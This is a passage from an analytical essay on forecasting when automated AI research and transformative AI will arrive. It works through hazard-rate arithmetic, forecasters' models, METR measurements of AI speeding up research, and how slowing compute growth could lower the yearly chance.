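Faster doubling alone brings the date forward by 18 months, and the lower threshold alone brings it forward by nine months. According to the AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than the dates in the table because the full model lets growth speed up.

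### Why the yearly chance climbs to a peak

Uncertainty about the doubling time and the threshold turns a single forecast date into a distribution. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the doubling time is between 2 and 8 months, and 80% sure that between 5.2 and 20.8 doublings remain, which corresponds to thresholds from 55 hours of work to about 1,300 years. The range is extreme, but the AI Futures Project doubts that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

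If the two quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so does the arrival time, which is their product. Its median is 10.4 × 4 months, or about 3.5 years. The standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.765, and the chance of arrival within t years is

F(t) = Φ(ln(t/3.46) / 0.765)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Year | Arrived by the end of the year | Chance that year, given no earlier arrival |
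|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 43% | 25% |
| 4 | 58% | 26% |
| 7 | 82% | 24% |
| 10 | 92% | 22% |
| 15 | 97% | 18% |

The hazard rate starts low because only a very fast trend combined with a very low threshold would produce an Automated Coder in the first year. It rises as more plausible combinations reach the milestone. After the fourth year it declines, because the combinations that haven't reached it increasingly have slow growth or a high threshold. Kokotajlo's January curve for expert-level AI rises and falls in the same way.

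The yearly chance peaks higher and later for a more confident forecaster. If both ranges shrink to a factor of 1.5 either side of the median, the chance is only 0.3% in the first year and reaches 47% in the seventh.

### Whether each doubling gets easier

So far the doubling time has been uncertain but constant. The AI Futures Model also allows each doubling to take less time than the one before, for instance because an AI that can manage a month-long project already has most of the skills for a two-month one. If each doubling takes a fraction d of the time of the last, and the first takes D months, N doublings take

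D × (1 − d^N) / (1 − d)

With a first doubling of 4 months, this gives the following waits.

| Each doubling takes | One-year threshold | 1,300-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | 36 months |
| 5% less time | 33 months | 52 months |
| The same time | 42 months | 83 months |
| 5% more time | 53 months | 140 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time, raising the threshold more than a thousandfold moves the forecast date back by only nine months. The horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.1 = 40 months, so every threshold, however high, is reached before August 2029. Adopting this curve in effect sets an end date, as a uniform prior does.

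Outside critics of the *AI 2027* forecast focused on how much the model's structure determined its result. In 2025, titotal argued in a long critique that the model was flawed in its construction and reflected its designers' assumptions. Nostalgebraist added that the model gave readers who did not already accept the arguments for an intelligence explosion no reason to do so. Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed the criticisms with titotal and replied in public. Their supporters answered that a model's purpose is to set out its makers' beliefs so that others can dispute them. This is a fair defence of publishing the model, but it implies that the model is weak evidence for its own conclusion.

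Lifland had not fully trusted the old model either. It forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2028, while his own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. FutureSearch (2025), which had contributed to the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. If the hazard rate were constant, FutureSearch's yearly chance would be about a third of the other forecasters'.

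The new model still has this problem. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that changing only the parameter for whether doublings get easier could move the new model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that nobody can estimate this parameter well because the time horizon is too loosely defined.

If a forecaster cannot choose between those dates, their yearly chance falls quickly if the early date passes without an Automated Coder. For example, a forecaster might give equal weight to two theories, each with a constant yearly chance. The fast theory has a median two years away (29% a year), and the slow one has a median 23 years away (3% a year). The combined hazard rate starts at 16%. After five years without an Automated Coder, the weight on the fast theory falls to 17% and the hazard rate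 to 7.5%.

In a well-known 1960 forecast, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*). Population growth slowed instead, and that date has just passed. We can infer little about AI from one failed forecast, but the curve did fit the data available in 1960. A curve that fits past time horizons well could fail in the same way if what drives them changes.

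### How well anyone can measure the horizon

The present level of the trend is also uncertain. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for the model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contain few long tasks and the best models now solve most of them. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but that she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

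The interval spans 3.6 doublings. At four months each, that is more than 14 months of uncertainty about where the trend stands today, not counting uncertainty about its future.

The choice of tasks makes a comparable difference. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI systems have a time horizon about 20 times longer than on METR's tests, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at the same pace. The randomly picked tasks seem the better guide to when an AI company could do without human engineers, which favors somewhat later dates than METR's tests suggest.

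### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to set the compute the Automated Coder needs. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the excess over 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo estimated a starting uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

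| Input changed | Value | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Present uplift | 1.4 | December 2028 |
| Present uplift | 1.04 | About the end of April 2030 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold | 32 | September 2028 |
| Threshold | 100 | May 2029 |

The threshold matters much less than it does for the time horizon, since even a fivefold error in it moves the date by only a year. The present uplift matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for it. That figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this range was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

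Surveys of Anthropic's staff point the other way. Their estimates of how much AI helps them rose from a factor of 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned a model that was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. Employees probably overestimate the help they get, but a constant bias would distort the growth rate less than the level.

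The other new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. That revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The index currently rises about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow and assumes five- to sevenfold growth a year. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the forecast date by about 15 months.

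Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from every anchor, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because the same person guessed the inputs to each calculation, and the August update acknowledges that the group may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its existing views.

He also used a check that does not depend on the model. Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare events with the dates in *AI 2027* to estimate how fast events are unfolding relative to the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February, and they later revised the estimate to 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

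### Halstead's adjustment as a second theory

Halstead cut the model's 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. This judgemental adjustment assumes a yearly chance of 24% rather than 30% over the 3.4 years to January 2030, and 13% rather than 20% over the next five.

A mixture that gives 80% of the weight to the model and 20% to a theory in which the yearly chance is a constant 6% reproduces his figures. The constant rate yields 19% by January 2030 and 40% by January 2035, so the mixture yields 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 19% ≈ 60% and 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

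Halstead did not derive his numbers from this mixture, but they imply that the weight on the slow theory should double to 40% if there is no Automated Coder by January 2030, and reach 60% if there is still none by January 2035. The slow theory fits his reasons, which include unknown factors outside the model and the possibility that AI systems' judgement and reliability will improve more slowly than their technical skill. Someone who thinks a model of this kind has more than a one-in-five chance of being badly wrong should cut the forecast further.

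### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa built his own model partly to find out which of the 33 parameters matter. It has eight, and he chose conservative assumptions for it. Time horizons play no part, AI systems never automate all of AI research, and humans remain the bottleneck on whatever AI cannot yet do. If S is the efficiency of algorithms, L human labour, C computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do, then

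dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

The first factor contains the feedback. When AI can do half the tasks, the same people concentrate on the other half, which doubles the labour on each. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The share f follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds f/(1 − f) growing by a factor of e (about 2.7) each time effective compute (C × S) grows by a factor of e^(1/v).

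The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and a rough calculation without the feedback comes close. Kwa puts f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. From the midpoint of 0.375, the odds must rise from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165, which is an increase of 5.1 in the natural log. He has computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or 2.56 in the natural log. If the log odds rise by v for each unit increase in the log of effective compute, the wait is 5.1/(2.56v) years.

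| 1/v | Share automated in January 2026 | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (fastest) | 37.5% | End of 2028 |
| 2.85 (middle) | 37.5% | September 2031 |
| 4.2 (slowest) | 37.5% | Spring 2034 |
| 2.85 | 25% | Spring 2032 |
| 2.85 | 50% | Early 2031 |

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, slower automation (a higher 1/v) and faster-growing difficulty (a higher β) delay the date most, and the other parameters have modest effects. The median moves into 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and a β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034. Moving it past 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β. The split between labour and computing power matters little, because both are growing fast. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

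That conclusion depends heavily on the limits he set on his parameters. If 1/v is the only uncertain input, his range implies hazard rates of about 7% in 2029, 23% in 2030, 46% in 2031, 67% in 2032 and 93% in 2033. As under a uniform prior, the rate approaches 100% because the forecast gives no probability to dates beyond the end of the range. Varying the other parameters too weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Kwa calls his ranges educated guesses, and he doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

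Even so, his result is a useful check on the AI Futures Model. A much simpler calculation, without the disputed parameter or a final jump to full automation, still puts the milestone within about six years.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

By November 2026 there was direct evidence on the feedback these models assume. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

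The figure is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

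METR attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli thinks the compute Anthropic uses for experiments is a likely cause. The cause matters to the forecast because more compute raises the yearly chance of reaching a milestone only while the company can keep buying it, whereas AI assistance improves as the models do. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

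The speed-up may have begun to matter before Anthropic acknowledged it. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, used a different measure. By mid-August, coding agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and staff were delegating more complex tasks to them. Li and colleagues point out that these figures describe operations and do not estimate how much research labour the agents add. OpenAI also noted that growth in computing power is a confounding factor, and that human steering and bottlenecks still matter. The 3.1 figure therefore cannot stand in for f, the share of automated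 tasks in Kwa's model.

### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times, which they got by adding roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

The group responded by forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways, most of them simple extrapolations.

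| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

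If the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, they show slower growth and the model's date moves later. All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029, or about 25% a year. "Likely" means at least a 50% chance between 10 November 2026 and the end of 2027, which is at least 46% a year.

Faster progress alone accounts for most of this increase. If the chance per unit of progress stays the same and progress runs 1.9 times as fast, a yearly chance of 25% becomes 42%. This calculation overstates the effect because the August forecast already included some acceleration, but it shows how directly a measured speed converts into a hazard rate.

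The size of the revision therefore depends on how precise METR's estimate is. Suppose the AI-driven speed-up is either 1.2 or 1.7, and a forecaster who trusts the August model gives odds of 24 to 1 against 1.7. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the total speed-up would be 1.25 or 1.875. With the benchmark's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, METR's result is about 32 times as likely under the higher value, which raises the probability of 1.7 from 4% to 57%. If METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3 is read as a 90% interval, the result is only about five times as likely, and the probability rises to 18%. Lifland and colleagues come closer to the first answer. They had some reason to, because several trends agreed, but they also suspected that the August model was wrong and had not worked out why.

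All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In the same update, the group urges companies and governments to pause or pace it. If they did, the assumption would no longer hold, and a year without a Superhuman AI Researcher would not be evidence against the forecast.

### Lumpy progress

The models described so far treat progress as a smooth curve, so all the uncertainty lies in the inputs. Li and colleagues studied what happens if research instead advances in separate steps that arrive at random. In their model, each step multiplies capability by a fixed factor, and the next comes sooner because better AI does more research. Capability becomes infinite after a finite time, which they treat as a feature of the mathematics and not a prediction. Under their illustrative settings, smooth progress reaches that point in 16.7 months. This table shows how that time changes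 with step size.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Mean wait | 5% to 95% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Large steps in progress make both an early and a late arrival more likely. If progress consists of many tiny improvements, the arrival date is fixed and the hazard rate is almost zero until just before it. A single enormous breakthrough instead gives an exponential prior, which has a constant hazard rate. Someone who thinks AGI depends on one or two missing ideas should therefore expect a flatter hazard rate than the AI Futures Model produces, and a higher chance of AGI in the coming months.

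The forecast's expected date drifts later between improvements and jumps earlier with each one. Even with every parameter known, the uncertainty stays large relative to the time left. If each improvement doubles capability, the remaining wait averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of about 2.1 to 7.1 times.

Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback lengthens the wait far more than random timing does. Li and colleagues took an existing estimate of r, the return to research effort divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself only if r is above 1, which has a 74% probability under the distribution they chose. In those cases, if progress is smooth, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of the waits exceed five years and 7.4% exceed ten.

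With the 26% of cases in which the acceleration never sustains itself included, the survival probability is 63% after 17.3 months, 37% after five years and 31% after ten. The yearly chance averages 28% over the first 17.3 months, 14% from then to the fifth year and 3% over the next five years. As these illustrative numbers show, a forecast can put more than a third of its probability within a year and a half and still leave nearly a third for waits of over ten years.

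## Whether the yearly chance falls when growth in computing power slows

The trends that the AI Futures Project extends depend on inputs that multiply every year. According to a well-known argument, transformative AI will arrive either around 2030 or much later, because growth in computing power has driven progress and cannot keep its present pace into the 2030s. If so, the yearly chance of its arrival is high now and will drop when growth slows.

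The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, described the outlook for AGI as "this decade or bust", by which he meant a lower chance per year after 2030. The compute used to train leading systems had grown more than fourfold a year. He argued that once this growth slowed after 2030, most progress would have to come from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones.

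Patel also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any office work. If the yearly chance falls to a fifth of its former level after 2030, that forecast implies about a 48% chance by the end of 2030. Without the drop, it implies 42%.

He called AGI timelines "very lognormal", but under a lognormal distribution the yearly chance falls too slowly to support his argument. In the earlier example of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the yearly chance peaked at 26% in the fourth year and was still 18% in the fifteenth. A steep fall needs a separate cause, such as a limit on growth.

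### Money, chips and electricity

*Will we have AGI by 2030?* gives figures for these limits. Benjamin Todd of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published it in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026.

Money is the loosest limit on growth in computing power. Todd estimates that a training run possible around 2028 would need a computing cluster costing about $60 billion, and that spending on training has grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster would cost about $940 billion in 2031 and $5.9 trillion in 2033, or roughly a twentieth of the world's output. But leading AI companies already earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue grew at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, their revenue would pass $1 trillion a year in about 16 months, and at threefold growth it would do so in just over two years. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have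 most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel expected total AI investment to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade.

Chip production is harder to increase. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. After AI chip output doubles once more, it can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and those need lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Todd thinks that even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also becomes 30% more efficient a year, computing power grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, compared with three to five recently.

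Electricity is the next limit, since AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 and a further tenfold increase would take 40% or more. Todd notes that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the last five years and could invest far more if AI earned trillions. Limits on electricity and chip production would therefore slow growth in the early 2030s without setting a firm ceiling.

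### What a drop does to a forecast

Suppose the yearly chance of transformative AI is 15% from the end of 2026. If that chance stays constant, the median wait is 4.3 years (ln 0.5 / ln 0.85), and the chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2040 is 90% (1 − 0.85^14).

If the yearly chance falls to 3% after 2030, the survival probability is 0.85^4 = 52.2% after the first four years and takes another 1.4 years to reach 50%, so the median wait is 5.4 years. But by 2040 the survival probability falls only to 0.522 × 0.97^10 = 38.5%, so the chance of reaching the milestone by then is 61.5%.

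If 2030 ends without transformative AI, the median remaining wait is 4.3 years for a forecaster who expects no drop in the yearly chance and nearly 23 years for one who expects a drop.

The medians of 4.3 and 5.4 years are close only because the cumulative probability reaches 50% at about the time the yearly chance starts to drop. Todd puts the turning point between 2028 and 2032, and the gap between the medians depends heavily on that date.

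| 15% a year until | Median wait from the end of 2026 | Chance by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028, then 3% | 14.1 years | 49.9% |
| End of 2030, then 3% | 5.4 years | 61.5% |
| End of 2032, then 3% | 4.3 years | 70.4% |
| No drop | 4.3 years | 89.7% |

If growth in computing power slows two years earlier than expected, the median date for the milestone moves from 2032 to 2041. If the yearly chance instead falls gradually, by two percentage points a year from 2031 until it reaches 3% in 2036, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2040 is 72%.

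### How far the yearly chance would fall

The 3% is an assumption, and Todd's own estimates of the slowdown support a smaller drop. He thinks that with compute growing 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply, it might take five to seven.

If each unit of progress brings the same chance of success, a yearly chance of 15% at today's speed becomes 1 − 0.85^s when progress slows to a fraction s of that speed. The last column assumes that the slowdown starts at the end of 2030.

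| Two years' progress takes | Yearly chance after 2030 | Chance by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.3% | 82% |
| 5 years | 6.3% | 73% |
| 7 years | 4.5% | 67% |

To reach 3% by slowing down alone, two years' progress would have to take almost eleven.

Todd's odds also imply a modest drop. He gives, very roughly, 40% to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to its arrival later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and warns that these estimates can move by 25 points from day to day. If the first period ends with 2029, the yearly chance averages 15% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. If it ends a year earlier, the figures are 21% and 9%. He writes that the yearly chance falls substantially after 2028–2032, but his odds imply a fall of at most a little over half before 2036.

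A steeper fall makes sense for a forecaster who is also unsure how hard the problem is, as in the earlier examples with two theories. If the forecaster gives equal weight to yearly chances of 28% and 2%, the average falls from 15% to 7.9% after four years without transformative AI. If progress then slows to two-fifths of its previous speed, the yearly chance falls to 3.4%.

### Whether progress depends on larger training runs

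The argument that the yearly chance falls when compute growth slows assumes that progress has followed compute, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025.

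According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A commenter there points out that Kaplan wrote "most" models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. 80,000 Hours's leading explanation for Mythos's jump ahead of the trend is a larger run of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A company can therefore advance for a while on algorithms alone, but larger runs still seem to help.

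Kaplan's data also show capability rising with little change in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Comparisons between companies are less reliable than this one because the companies measure loss on different data and run the index under different settings.

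An outside estimate supports Kaplan on the speed of algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. According to Epoch AI, they then combined the trend in capability with data on training compute to separate gains due to larger runs from those due to better software. They found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This is higher than the usual estimate of threefold, and further from the 30% a year that Cotra assumed in 2020.

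Faster algorithmic progress weakens the argument from compute limits only if algorithms can keep improving without fast growth in compute. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to describe this:

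speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Charles Jones's model of research, which Davidson used to justify counting effort in percentages, implies that in the long run software improves at a rate proportional to the growth of this combined input of labor and compute. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, growing roughly 1.8-fold a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, the combined input grows by 0.55 ln 1.8 + 0.45 ln 4 = 0.95 a year in natural logs. If compute growth drops to 1.56-fold a year, the combined input's growth falls to 0.52, or 55% of today's rate. If the workforce also grows only 10% a year, it falls to 0.25, or 27% of today's rate.

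The table shows how many years it would then take to make two years' progress at today's pace, measured in effective compute.

| What drives progress today | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms slow with research compute | Hiring slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute fourfold a year, algorithms threefold | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Training compute fourfold, algorithms sixfold | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
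| Algorithms alone | 2.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

The first column supports Kaplan's side, because a compute limit matters less when algorithms contribute more. That advantage disappears in the last column, because algorithms need growing inputs too. The second and third columns are close to Todd's ranges of three to five and five to seven years, although he did not use this formula. The exponents are rough. Software progress would also take years to settle at its new rate, so the yearly chance would fall gradually rather than all at once in 2031.

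Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stop growing, researchers miss some of the gains they would have found. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, a period in which runs grow little, and concludes that the effect is small.

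### Evidence from slower growth in compute

Growth in the world's computing power has already slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. METR nevertheless found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026.

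One company's compute can grow faster than the world's, which weakens this evidence against the argument. The August interview with Dylan Patel included a forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI would control most of the world's usable compute by 2028. A leading company could therefore delay the slowdown in its own compute growth by taking a larger share, but once it has most of the world's chips, its compute can grow only slightly faster than the total.

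Tadepalli argues that compute purchases have already contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for this, he puts AI's own share of the acceleration at under half, compared with METR's 80%. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour with compute fixed raises the speed of progress 1.46-fold, while doubling both raises it twofold. If Tadepalli is right, some of today's high yearly chance depends on compute purchases that cannot continue at the same rate.

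In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI by having companies move compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Their rough estimate is that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration caused by AI improving AI) by a year.

In their example, a company now spends 64% of its compute on such research. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting that share to 15% slows progress to (15/64)^0.45, or 52%, of its former speed. An event that was a year away would then be almost two years away, which agrees with their estimate. The formula leaves out AI researchers, which also need compute to run, so the cap might cause a longer delay.

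Unlike a single cut, slower growth in computing power puts a company further behind the old trend every year. After five years of 1.56-fold annual growth instead of fourfold, the company has about 1/110 of the compute it would have had. The formula then gives a research speed about an eighth of what it would otherwise have been.

AI labour could fill part of this gap. To keep algorithms improving at today's rate while compute grows 1.56-fold a year, research labour would have to grow 3.9-fold a year, far more than hiring people could provide. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold. If that capacity kept outgrowing compute by the same ratio, 1.56-fold growth in compute would give 2.8-fold growth in agents. The rest would have to come from agents becoming better researchers, as they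 do in models where AI speeds up its own development.

### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Patel has since changed his forecast. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected "actual AGI" within a decade or two. Earlier in 2026, he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If "by 2030" means a better than even chance by the end of that year, the yearly chance is at least 15%.

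Patel changed his mind mostly because of progress in mathematics. AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He accepts that this progress has favoured questions whose answers can be checked, but he thinks AI research consists largely of such questions. Mathematicians want to understand, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

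These reasons apply to the second half of Patel's 2025 argument, that the easy algorithmic ideas would be gone by 2030. If AI systems can find easy ideas that people overlooked, more remain than he thought. The transformer example shows that people overlook good ideas, but not how many remain. Patel's new date falls before limits on compute are likely to slow its growth. A forecaster can accept that date and still expect the yearly chance to fall if 2030 passes without such an AI.

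Ege Erdil, who helped devise the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to Patel's summary. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Over the 25 months to the start of 2029, these are equivalent to yearly chances of about 10% and at least 28%. Erdil still expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

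Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation almost immediately, his figures imply a survival probability of 80% at the start of 2029 and 50% at the end of 2040. His yearly chance would then fall by more than half after 2028, to about 4%, roughly as expected from the argument about compute limits. But full automation includes physical work, and AI that outperforms every expert might need years to build the necessary robots and factories. In that case, his yearly chance of full automation before 2029 is below 10%, and it falls less after 2028 or not at all.

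## What the choice of prior changes in decisions

For the coming year, Davidson's calendar-year prior gives AGI a chance of about 0.3%, while some forecasters in November 2026 put the chance of expert-level AI above 30%. How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Someone starting a five-year project needs to know the chance that the milestone will not arrive before the project ends, which is above 90% under every simple prior. Someone preparing for an early arrival needs to know the chance that it will arrive within those five years, which is about seven times as high under the log-uniform prior as under Davidson's.

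### A project that takes five years

Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and most of them hold broad distributions themselves. In March 2026, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years, and an 80% chance that it arrives in 3 to 100 years. These figures imply a yearly chance of arrival of about 3.5% until 2029, 5.7% until 2031, 6.5% until 2038 and 1.8% after that.

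He applies the forecast to writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. The forecast gives an 80% chance that transformative AI won't arrive in that time. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book's expected value is 80% of what it would be without that risk.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the essay, gave a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. That milestone probably comes earlier than Ord's. The table compares these forecasts with the simple priors from the end of 2026. The "needed advantage" is 1 divided by the survival probability. A project must be that many times as valuable as an immediate alternative to remain the better choice.

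| Forecast | Too late, five-year project | Needed advantage | Too late, ten-year project | Needed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, first-trial probability 1/300 | 1.3% | 1.01 | 2.6% | 1.03 |
| Exponential, median 75 years | 4.5% | 1.05 | 8.8% | 1.10 |
| Uniform, ending in 2106 | 6.3% | 1.07 | 12.5% | 1.14 |
| Laplace's rule | 6.6% | 1.07 | 12.3% | 1.14 |
| Log-uniform, ending in 2106 | 9.1% | 1.10 | 17.5% | 1.21 |
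| Ord | 20% | 1.25 | 43% | 1.75 |
| Greenblatt | 50% | 2.0 | 78% | 4.5 |

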